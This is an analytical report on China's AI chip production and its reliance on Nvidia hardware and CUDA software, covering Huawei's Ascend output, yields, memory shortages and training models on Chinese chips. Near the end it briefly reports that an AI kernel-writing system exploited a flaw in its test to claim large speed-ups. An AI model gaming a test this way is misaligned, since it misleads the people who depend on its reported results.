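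Washington may tighten the controls again. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) mentions possible new limits on chip-making equipment and AI memory. On 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government would tighten controls on high-end chips if it confirmed that some of the most advanced had reached China.

### Beijing's own restrictions

China has also been limiting what its companies buy from Nvidia. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to question it about security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

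The same thing happened with the H200 on a larger scale. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but in July 2026, six months after the new policy began, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

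By then, around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, so the chips in Hong Kong came to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the overseas computing power that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to be renting at the end of the year.

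China's commerce ministry nevertheless objected that the November rule disrupted normal trade, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Beijing probably held the H200s back to preserve demand for Chinese chips and to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. It seems to have been rationing American chips, letting in enough to help its leading companies but not enough to meet all their needs. Some of China's shortage of computing power in late 2026 therefore resulted from Beijing's own decisions.

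## How far can Huawei and SMIC replace foreign AI chips?

Huawei and SMIC can already replace foreign chips in much of China's everyday AI work, but they produce only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia will sell. About a third of those Ascends need foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. China is strong in chip design and packaging but weakest in lithography and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where export controls are also tightest.

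### What the Mate 60 proved

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that used the Kirin 9000S, a processor Huawei had designed. Huawei did not reveal who had made the chip, but TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC had made it using a 7-nanometre process. Huawei had lost TSMC as its manufacturer three years earlier and SMIC had no EUV machines, so the chip embarrassed Washington. The phone also contained memory from SK Hynix, a South Korean company.

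The Mate 60 proved that SMIC could make enough 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines to supply a popular phone. Huawei kept shipping products with Kirin chips, and Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* reports the company's count of 100 million between 2023 and October 2026. But the phone revealed little about what the chips cost to make or how many SMIC had to throw away, because a maker of expensive phones can absorb a lot of waste. Phone chips are also far smaller than AI chips, which makes them much easier to manufacture.

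### Why the new Ascend chips have smaller dies

SMIC makes up for its lack of EUV with repeated DUV exposures, which are slower. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P, which is used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. A teardown of a newer Huawei phone chip found that SMIC was still increasing transistor density, but that its chips used power much less efficiently than foreign ones (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

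Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser, and thinks SMIC will not get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. TSMC plans to reach 1.6 nanometres by 2028 and 1.4 by 2029, so it should keep its twofold advantage in density.

For AI chips, yield matters as much as density. Yield is the share of chips that work. A factory prints many copies of a chip on each wafer, a disc of silicon, and then cuts them apart into dies. Dust and printing errors land more or less at random, and a single one in the wrong place can ruin a die. If a wafer has D defects per square centimetre and each die covers A square centimetres, then in the simplest model:

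yield = e^(−A × D)

Suppose the defect density, D, is 0.2 per square centimetre. This number is only illustrative, because chipmakers keep the real figures secret. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The area of each die, A, is therefore 6.65 square centimetres, and the yield would be e^(−1.33), or about 26%. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, so the yield would be e^(−0.8), or about 45%.

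More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies, ignoring waste at the edges. About 28 would work, enough for 14 chips. It has room for about 177 of the smaller dies, and about 79 would work, enough for nearly 40 chips.

The smaller dies do make for a weaker chip. The 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, while Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.8 of an H100 for the 910C. But at these yields a wafer of 950s would still provide about 20 H100-equivalents, against 11 for a wafer of 910Cs. (Real yields may be less punishing, because a designer can switch off the damaged part of a die and sell the rest.)

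In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire noted that Huawei's roadmap showed its next chip performing worse than its current one. McGuire suggested that Huawei was struggling to make powerful AI chips at home, and that TSMC might have made most or even all of the earlier ones. The yield calculation supports the first suggestion. Huawei could use large dies when TSMC was making them, but smaller dies are a sensible choice for a company that has to rely on SMIC.

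### How much of the earlier Ascends was foreign

The Ascend 910C was a Chinese design made mostly from foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2024, Huawei obtained roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo. McGuire puts the total Huawei obtained at nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024.

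That is enough to account for almost everything Huawei sold. Epoch AI counts about 300,000 of the older 910B, which has one logic die, and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 and 2025. It expects another 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, making all of these would take almost exactly 3 million dies. SMIC probably made some dies too, but Huawei's 2025 sales are poor evidence of that.

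The memory came from a stockpile of about 13 million stacks of HBM that Chinese companies bought in the last months of 2024, before the American restrictions took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and will use up the last in 2026. A stockpile like this can make a country look self-reliant for a year or two while it still depends on foreign suppliers.

### Where the 1.5 million chips come from

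Epoch AI reached its estimate for 2026 by working out how many chips each source of memory could support, because Huawei is shorter of memory than of anything else:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
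| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei seems to have designed the 950 around this shortage. A language model first processes the question, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer, which depends much more on fast memory. The 950PR handles the first stage, and its memory supplies only 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which uses the same logic dies but has memory that supplies 4 terabytes a second, so it can handle the second stage.

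Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the combined peak speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have that of 23 million H100s. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each has on average six to seven times the computing power, so its total is about 26 times Huawei's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, Huawei's total is only 6% of Nvidia's. The gap in practice is probably somewhat wider, because Huawei's software gets less out of its chips.

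The 510,000 chips with foreign HBM make up a third of Huawei's output but about 43% of its computing power, because the 910C is the more powerful chip. Some of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from sudden jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative.

The overall total of 1.5 million is more secure. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to the market research firm IDC. It would have to ship over 900,000 more in the second half, which is a lot but not implausible with the 950DT arriving late in the year. Demand is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with orders.

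Earlier forecasts were mostly too low. McGuire reports that in June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. IDC counted 812,000 from Huawei alone, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展*, a Chinese news report. The department may have left out chips with dies from TSMC, which would explain much of the difference. McGuire's deliberately extreme case of 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026 was about right for 2025. But even in that case, Huawei would have only 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4% in 2026, so his main conclusion holds even though his central estimate was too low.

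### CXMT and the memory shortage

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the country's best hope of ending its HBM shortage and is already a serious competitor in ordinary memory. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) quotes someone in the phone industry who considers CXMT's latest phone memory equal to the leading foreign products in specifications, though the company still trails in server memory. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT's revenue reached $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times that of a year earlier. Part of the increase came from higher prices caused by a worldwide shortage, so output grew much less than revenue.

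HBM is harder to make. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that each die in the stack is three or four times as large as an ordinary memory die. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, in memory as in logic, and one bad die or connection can ruin the stack.

CXMT planned to start making HBM3, the generation used in the original H100, in the first half of 2026, but the start slipped to the second half, according to Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* says that by August CXMT was also making small quantities of the next generation, HBM3E, which Alibaba's chip unit and the chip designer Cambricon were testing. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with around 70% of SK Hynix's, according to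 Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. CXMT still expected to start limited production by the end of the year, because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory that they will buy it. Some have been buying foreign HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%.

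*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming a supplier. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM will go into 240,000 chips in 2026. Huawei may be getting more from CXMT than outsiders know, or it may be using more foreign memory than Epoch AI thinks. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total would fall by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, to 3.3% of Nvidia's. The uncertainty therefore matters little to the comparison for 2026, but much more to any forecast of what China can do once the stockpile is gone.

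Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, while Nvidia could make nearly 100 million. The forecast is based on estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028.

China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should ease between 2026 and 2028, while the weakness of Huawei's chips should become a bigger problem. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as China can make for Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia can therefore produce almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese HBM. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in HBM should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage in computing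 power per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times.

Smuggled HBM could help, but Huawei would need an enormous amount. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

### Packaging and bigger systems

A company that cannot make its transistors smaller can put more silicon into each chip, or more chips into each computer. Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips in each of the next two generations, the 960 and the 970. SMIC's new process can provide only a small part of that improvement, so most will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

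Packaging is one of China's strengths, because foreign chip companies have sent assembly work there for decades. YMTC, which makes storage chips, already bonds two layers of silicon directly, copper to copper, and Tom's Hardware expects YMTC to use that skill to assemble HBM (*China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*). Huawei wants to use the same kind of bonding to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its 2026 phone chip is partly stacked, and Huawei says this increased transistor density by 54%.

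Stacking makes the yield problem worse, since both dies have to work. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's phone dies were good, about half of the two-die stacks would be too. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies the size of the largest AI chips would be good, and only about 1% of two-die stacks would work. This is probably why Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack much denser dies two years earlier. A factory can test dies before bonding them to avoid some of the waste, but it is also much harder to remove heat from two layers of a powerful AI chip.

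Export controls still don't cover most of the tools for this kind of bonding, so it is one of the few ways China can improve its chips with foreign help. Besi, a Dutch company that makes bonding machines, got 45% of its revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Huawei's plan to become more self-reliant therefore still depends partly on imported bonding machines, which the Netherlands could decide to restrict too.

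Huawei is more competitive in connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Huawei's next system can link up to 8,192, although the working version it showed in July 2026 had 1,024. Chips at opposite ends of such a large system share connections, so it works well only if the software keeps most communication between neighbouring chips. Huawei said in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its large Ascend systems. It also brought forward the next chip for them, the 960DT, by nine months to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

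These systems let Huawei offer a customer as much computing power as Nvidia can, if the customer has the space, the electricity and many Ascend chips, but they don't increase the number of Ascends Huawei can make.

### Tools, and the EUV prototype

Chinese toolmakers have quickly increased their share of the domestic market. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, they once supplied only 10% to 15% of the chip-making equipment sold in China. Their share was 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. They now have 40% of the market for equipment used in etching and depositing thin films, two of the main steps in making a chip.

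CSIS thinks that these gains probably came mostly from tools for older chips. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, but 28 nanometres is several generations behind what an AI chip needs. A share of the whole market also doesn't show which steps lack a good Chinese replacement for foreign tools. A factory with Chinese furnaces and etching machines still needs a lithography machine to print a 7-nanometre chip, and SMIC's advanced lines depend on DUV machines from ASML.

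China is working on both DUV and EUV lithography machines. Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026) cites a report that an unnamed Chinese company has begun making immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its best chips. If the machines prove accurate and reliable, SMIC could expand without ASML. Over the next few years, that would probably matter more than Chinese EUV machines, because SMIC already knows how to make AI chips with DUV.

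China's EUV machine is a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. CSIS relays reports that former ASML engineers built it with parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. If so, China has people who understand how an EUV machine works. But Chinese companies have not shown that they can make the mirrors and light source themselves, or build machines that run all day in a factory. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese lithography machines capable of making more advanced chips until after 2030.

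### A larger share at home, a wider gap abroad

Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, by its chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). IDC counted about 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, of which Nvidia supplied 55% and Chinese companies 41%. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share was down to 34% and Huawei had 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit had 7% and Cambricon 5%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, finds that Chinese suppliers have passed half of the market but that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

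IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in six months, so its share of the Chinese market was not zero. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which models these were, or whether they included banned ones such as the B200. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* nevertheless describes Nvidia's share as effectively zero. It also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Huawei would take 62% of the domestic market in 2026, though Morgan Stanley may have been counting only Chinese suppliers.

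Huawei can take a larger share of the Chinese market while falling further behind Nvidia's better chips, because American and Chinese restrictions keep most of those chips out of China. Nvidia's shipments there fell by 44% in a year, which would have raised Huawei's share even if Huawei had sold no more chips. Huawei often competed with the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip with about a quarter of the arithmetic speed of the average Ascend from 2026. By Morgan Stanley's figures, the Ascend 950 runs AI models 50% to 150% faster than the H20, depending on the comparison.

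Outside China, Huawei would have to compete with Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion operations a second at a low precision useful for running models, while Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2 quadrillion. Epoch AI and McGuire both expect the performance gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17 times in 2027. Huawei compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips' memory supplies data at the same rate per dollar. That makes the 950DT a reasonable buy for some uses.

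Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in the number of chips it makes. Epoch AI's figures put its output at 18% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 25% in 2026. But Nvidia's chips are improving quickly, and Huawei's average chip has become weaker with the move to smaller dies, so Huawei's share of computing power has not risen with its share of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic AI computing power. At that share, the country's total output in 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's. Zhang cites a Chinese study with a similar result, which found that China supplied 6% of the world's AI chips by value in the first half of 2026 but accounted for 20% to 30% of demand. By this measure, China is far from being able to do without foreign chips, and a Chinese company that wants to train a leading model has good reason to prefer Nvidia's.

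For an AI agreement, though, Huawei's total computing power may matter more than its ratio to Nvidia's. A tenth of Huawei's output in 2026 comes to 88,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips worked together at half the efficiency that developers get from H100s, they could in about a week train a model that reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A cluster of that size is now plausible, since in July the Chinese company Sugon opened one that it says can hold more than 100,000 Chinese-designed chips. Leading models take far more computing power to train than the EU's threshold, so how much Huawei's chips matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit.

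Huawei's output could also grow a lot by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. This would be more than half of what Nvidia will sell in 2026, but less than a fifth of what it is likely to make in 2028.

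## Why is it hard to leave Nvidia's software?

Nvidia's software is hard to leave because an AI model runs on several layers of code, which programmers have spent almost twenty years tuning to Nvidia's chips. A developer who moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to replace or recheck most of that code. Chinese companies now routinely make this switch to run finished models. Training is harder to move, but in 2026 the delivery company Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on about 50,000 Chinese chips. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, reportedly still used Nvidia's chips to train its main model that year.

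### From a line of PyTorch to a chip

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework. One line of PyTorch might multiply a table of inputs by a table of parameters. That line does not depend on a particular chip, so in principle a developer can keep it when moving to Huawei's Ascend chips. But PyTorch needs a plugin, torch-npu, to run on them. The alternative is to rewrite the model in MindSpore, Huawei's own framework.

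*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, describes a small move of this kind. The researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips. They needed the torch-npu plugin for PyTorch and another plugin for vLLM, an open-source program that runs trained models. They also had to change some of the model's code and switch off PyTorch's compiler, which did not support the Ascend. The model then worked well, solving about 95% of a set of school maths problems. But this was an easy case, because the model was small and came from Huawei's own Pangu family.

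Libraries of ready-made routines sit below the framework. Nvidia's cuBLAS, for example, multiplies matrices, and CANN has its own routines for the same job. Problems start when a new model needs an operation that the library lacks or runs slowly. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, the model's design would have produced hundreds of small PyTorch operations. DeepSeek's engineers replaced most of them with merged ones, which reduces how often the chip writes results to memory and reads them back.

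A compiler turns all this into instructions for the chip and can merge some operations automatically. For the most demanding operations, engineers write kernels, small programs tuned to one type of chip. A kernel's author decides how to divide the data into pieces that fit in the chip's fastest memory, and when to fetch the next piece. These decisions do not transfer easily to other chips. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) explain in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that an Ascend has separate cores for multiplying matrices and for simpler arithmetic, and each kind can run its own code. Engineers may therefore have to redesign a kernel written for Nvidia's chips, as well as translate its instructions, before it runs well on an Ascend.

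Even Nvidia can make mistakes when adapting its software to a new model. One kernel in its software for running models was written for internal lists of numbers that are 4,096 long, but those in DeepSeek's V4-Pro are 7,168 long. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers removed the check that rejected other lengths. The software then ran without crashing but produced nonsense, and diagnosing the fault took more than a week.

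The last layer is communication between chips. Nvidia's library for this is NCCL, and Huawei's is HCCL. Large models such as V4 divide much of their work among "experts", parts of the model that sit on different chips, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The chips therefore have to exchange data with one another to reach the experts and collect their results. DeepSeek processes the experts in small groups, so one group can calculate while another is exchanging data. This made V4 run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions that did not merge calculation and communication.

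DeepSeek calculates that a chip can complete all of V4-Pro's communication while it does the arithmetic, provided it does no more than 6,144 operations for each byte its connection can carry. An Ascend 950 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a suitable precision, so it would need a connection of about 163 gigabytes a second, and its nominal connection is about six times faster. The hardware should be sufficient for this job, but only if somebody writes the software to run communication and arithmetic at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the method worked on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, though DeepSeek at first published only the CUDA version.

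### Why training is harder to move

When a finished model runs, data passes through it in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the model's errors, and a step that updates the parameters. Engineers therefore need kernels for the backward pass too, and the chips must store many intermediate results until the backward pass uses them.

Training also makes the chips depend on one another. A company can run a model on many small groups of chips, and if one chip fails, only a few users have to wait. In a training run, thousands of chips have to finish their share of each step before any can start the next. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. The software has to detect each failure and resume training without losing much work.

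Small numerical differences are another problem. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. In the backward pass, many processors contribute to the same total, and the order can depend on which finishes first.

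DeepSeek's engineers gave each processor its own running total and combined these totals in a fixed order, so repeating a training run produces exactly the same numbers. When a model's errors suddenly jump, engineers can repeat the step to find out whether the chip, the kernel or the model is at fault. This is particularly useful on a new chip, because any of the three could be the cause.

### Training on Chinese chips

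Developers use "pretraining" for the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and "post-training" for the shorter stage that teaches it to follow instructions and do particular tasks. The best-documented cases differ greatly in how much of this they moved:

| Model | Parameters | Chinese chips | What developers did on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | Not public | Ascend, number not public | Tried to train it in 2025 and failed |
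| Meituan LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | About 50,000, reportedly Ascend | All training and running |
| China Telecom Xing 4 | 17 billion active at a time | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pretraining |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Additional post-training by a team that included Huawei |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | 8 billion | About 1,000 from Moore Threads | All training |

The best-known case is DeepSeek's failure to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) recounts a Financial Times report, citing three people, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and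 kept the Ascends for running the model. The reports attribute the failure to persistent technical problems but don't say whether these were in the chips, the network or CANN.

Other companies had already trained models on Ascends by then, but they had needed a lot of help, and Huawei could hardly lend every customer hundreds of engineers. When the speech-recognition company iFlytek moved its training to Huawei in 2023, more than 1,000 engineers were working on the project at its headquarters at the peak, according to 凤凰网's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). China Telecom, which trained its TeleChat2 models on an Ascend cluster, thanked two Huawei teams for engineering support in its *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025).

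Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence that a company can now train a large model on Chinese chips. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) repeats the claim that it was the first model of its size to be trained this way. Meituan did not name the chips, but 凤凰网 learned that they were Ascends. The company had been working with Chinese chips since 2023. It wrote its own versions of several important operations to make their results repeatable, and rewrote some basic ones to make them more accurate. Developers who use Nvidia can usually get such code ready-made.

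Meituan also had to deal with faults in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. Better fault handling and automatic recovery cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). Pretraining LongCat-2.0 took a little over a month and used more than 35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

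Meituan's figures are detailed enough to estimate how much computing this took. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token on average. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass:

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

This is almost exactly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company has already trained a model of that scale without using Nvidia's chips or software for the training run.

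The cluster was inefficient, however. Meituan says it processed a little over a trillion tokens a day once the run was steady. With 50,000 chips, that comes to about 67 trillion useful operations a second for each chip, a sixth of what an H100 typically manages in training. If the chips were 910Cs, which have about 0.8 of an H100's peak speed, weaker hardware would explain little of this. Most of the loss would come from the software, the network or idle time. (The estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic needed for long texts, so the real figure is somewhat better.)

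China Telecom's later model, Xing 4, depends more heavily on Huawei's software. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that the developers pretrained it with Huawei's MindSpore framework, after studying how the model's shape would suit the matrix units and memory of Huawei's Ascend chips. So they changed the model, as well as the software it runs on, to fit the chip.

DeepSeek made a different choice with V4, released in April 2026. 凤凰网 cites reports that DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's chips, and suggests that it cared most about reaching the frontier quickly, while Meituan cared more about a secure supply. Six weeks after the release, a team that included Huawei did further post-training of V4-Pro on Ascend chips and updated all of its parameters, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). This was an advance over only running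 the model on Ascends, but the expensive pretraining was already finished.

### Running a model on release day

Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN were the only software stacks that ran DeepSeek's V4 well on the day it came out, according to Shan and colleagues. Only CUDA had run DeepSeek's previous generation well at its release. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei said in a livestream hours after V4's release that it had worked closely with DeepSeek beforehand. DeepSeek still warned that it could serve only a limited number of requests until Huawei shipped more of its new systems in the second half of the year.

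*DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reported shortly before V4's release that Nvidia and its main American competitor, AMD, had not received early access. Nvidia's chips could still run V4 because the volunteers and companies behind vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, supported it on CUDA immediately. AMD's MI355X produced only one or two tokens a second for each user, which is slower than most people read.

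AMD's engineers then raised the chip's output 110-fold in 26 days through 31 sets of software changes, as SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* documents. The multiple is a little misleading because the starting point was so poor, and some of the gain came from storing the model's numbers in a smaller format. But the hardware didn't change. A chip's published speed is a poor guide to how it performs for a customer on the first day, and a customer who judges it then may never come back.

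In November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, an article in the state-run Global Times, lists Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads among them and acknowledges that each chip still needed its own tuning. The model probably has 9 billion parameters, judging by its name. At two bytes each, they would take up 18 gigabytes and fit easily in the memory of one AI chip, so the chipmakers could avoid most of the problem of communication between chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is almost 180 times as large. On the day DeepSeek released V4, several smaller Chinese chipmakers had adapted only its lighter version, V4-Flash, according to TrendForce (2026).

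### Translators, shared languages and AI

The quickest way around CUDA would be to translate programs already compiled for Nvidia's chips so that they run on another chip. Nvidia's CUDA licence forbids reverse engineering the output of its tools for this purpose. The clause does not stop a company from rewriting its own source code, which is slower but produces kernels that suit the new chip.

The Soviet bloc copied IBM's instruction set to run IBM's software, so it had to wait for each new IBM design. Huawei's chips don't use Nvidia's instruction set, so Huawei has to get new kernels written but can design its next chip without waiting for Nvidia. Huawei can also use a lot of software that the Soviets would have had to copy, because PyTorch and vLLM are open source.

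DeepSeek prefers to write kernels in TileLang, an open-source language that leaves more of the detailed planning to a compiler. On 30 September 2026, it released tools for programming Huawei's Ascend chips and announced a joint system with Huawei of 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). DeepSeek called TileLang simpler than CUDA. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists TileLang and five pieces of DeepSeek's own software that gained Ascend support, including its libraries for multiplying matrices and for communication between experts. Other Chinese developers can now build on this software instead of repeating DeepSeek's work.

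Engineers still have to tune code for each chip, even when the chips share a programming language. DeepSeek's matrix and communication libraries, for example, have separate Ascend versions. Its engineers also still used CUDA as the standard for correctness, making TileLang able to match handwritten CUDA kernels bit for bit so they could check the new code against them.

FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is designed to cover more of the stack. It combines shared kernels, a compiler and communication software that are meant to work on chips from many makers. TrendForce reports that Moore Threads used it to run both versions of V4 on release day. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the chip's speed was lost by using FlagOS, or whether FlagOS could support a long training run.

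AI systems may lower the barrier further by writing kernels. The work suits them because a computer can time a new kernel and check its output against an old one's, but early results were modest. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models 250 PyTorch tasks, and even the best model matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of them. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) added Huawei's and Google's chips and found that models did worse on platforms where they had seen less code. Nvidia's long lead therefore gave it another advantage, because models had far more CUDA kernels to learn from.

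*AscendKernelGen* (2026) suggests that this advantage may not last. General-purpose models almost never wrote a working kernel for the study's harder Ascend tasks, but a model trained on Ascend examples wrote correct kernels for about 64% of them. AI systems have become much better at programming since these tests, and Huawei and DeepSeek have published more code for them to learn from. However, kernels written by AI need careful checking. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced huge speed-ups from an AI system that wrote CUDA kernels, then found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test. An error that causes no crash, like the one in Nvidia's V4 kernel, could also waste weeks of a training run.

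### Lock-in on the other side

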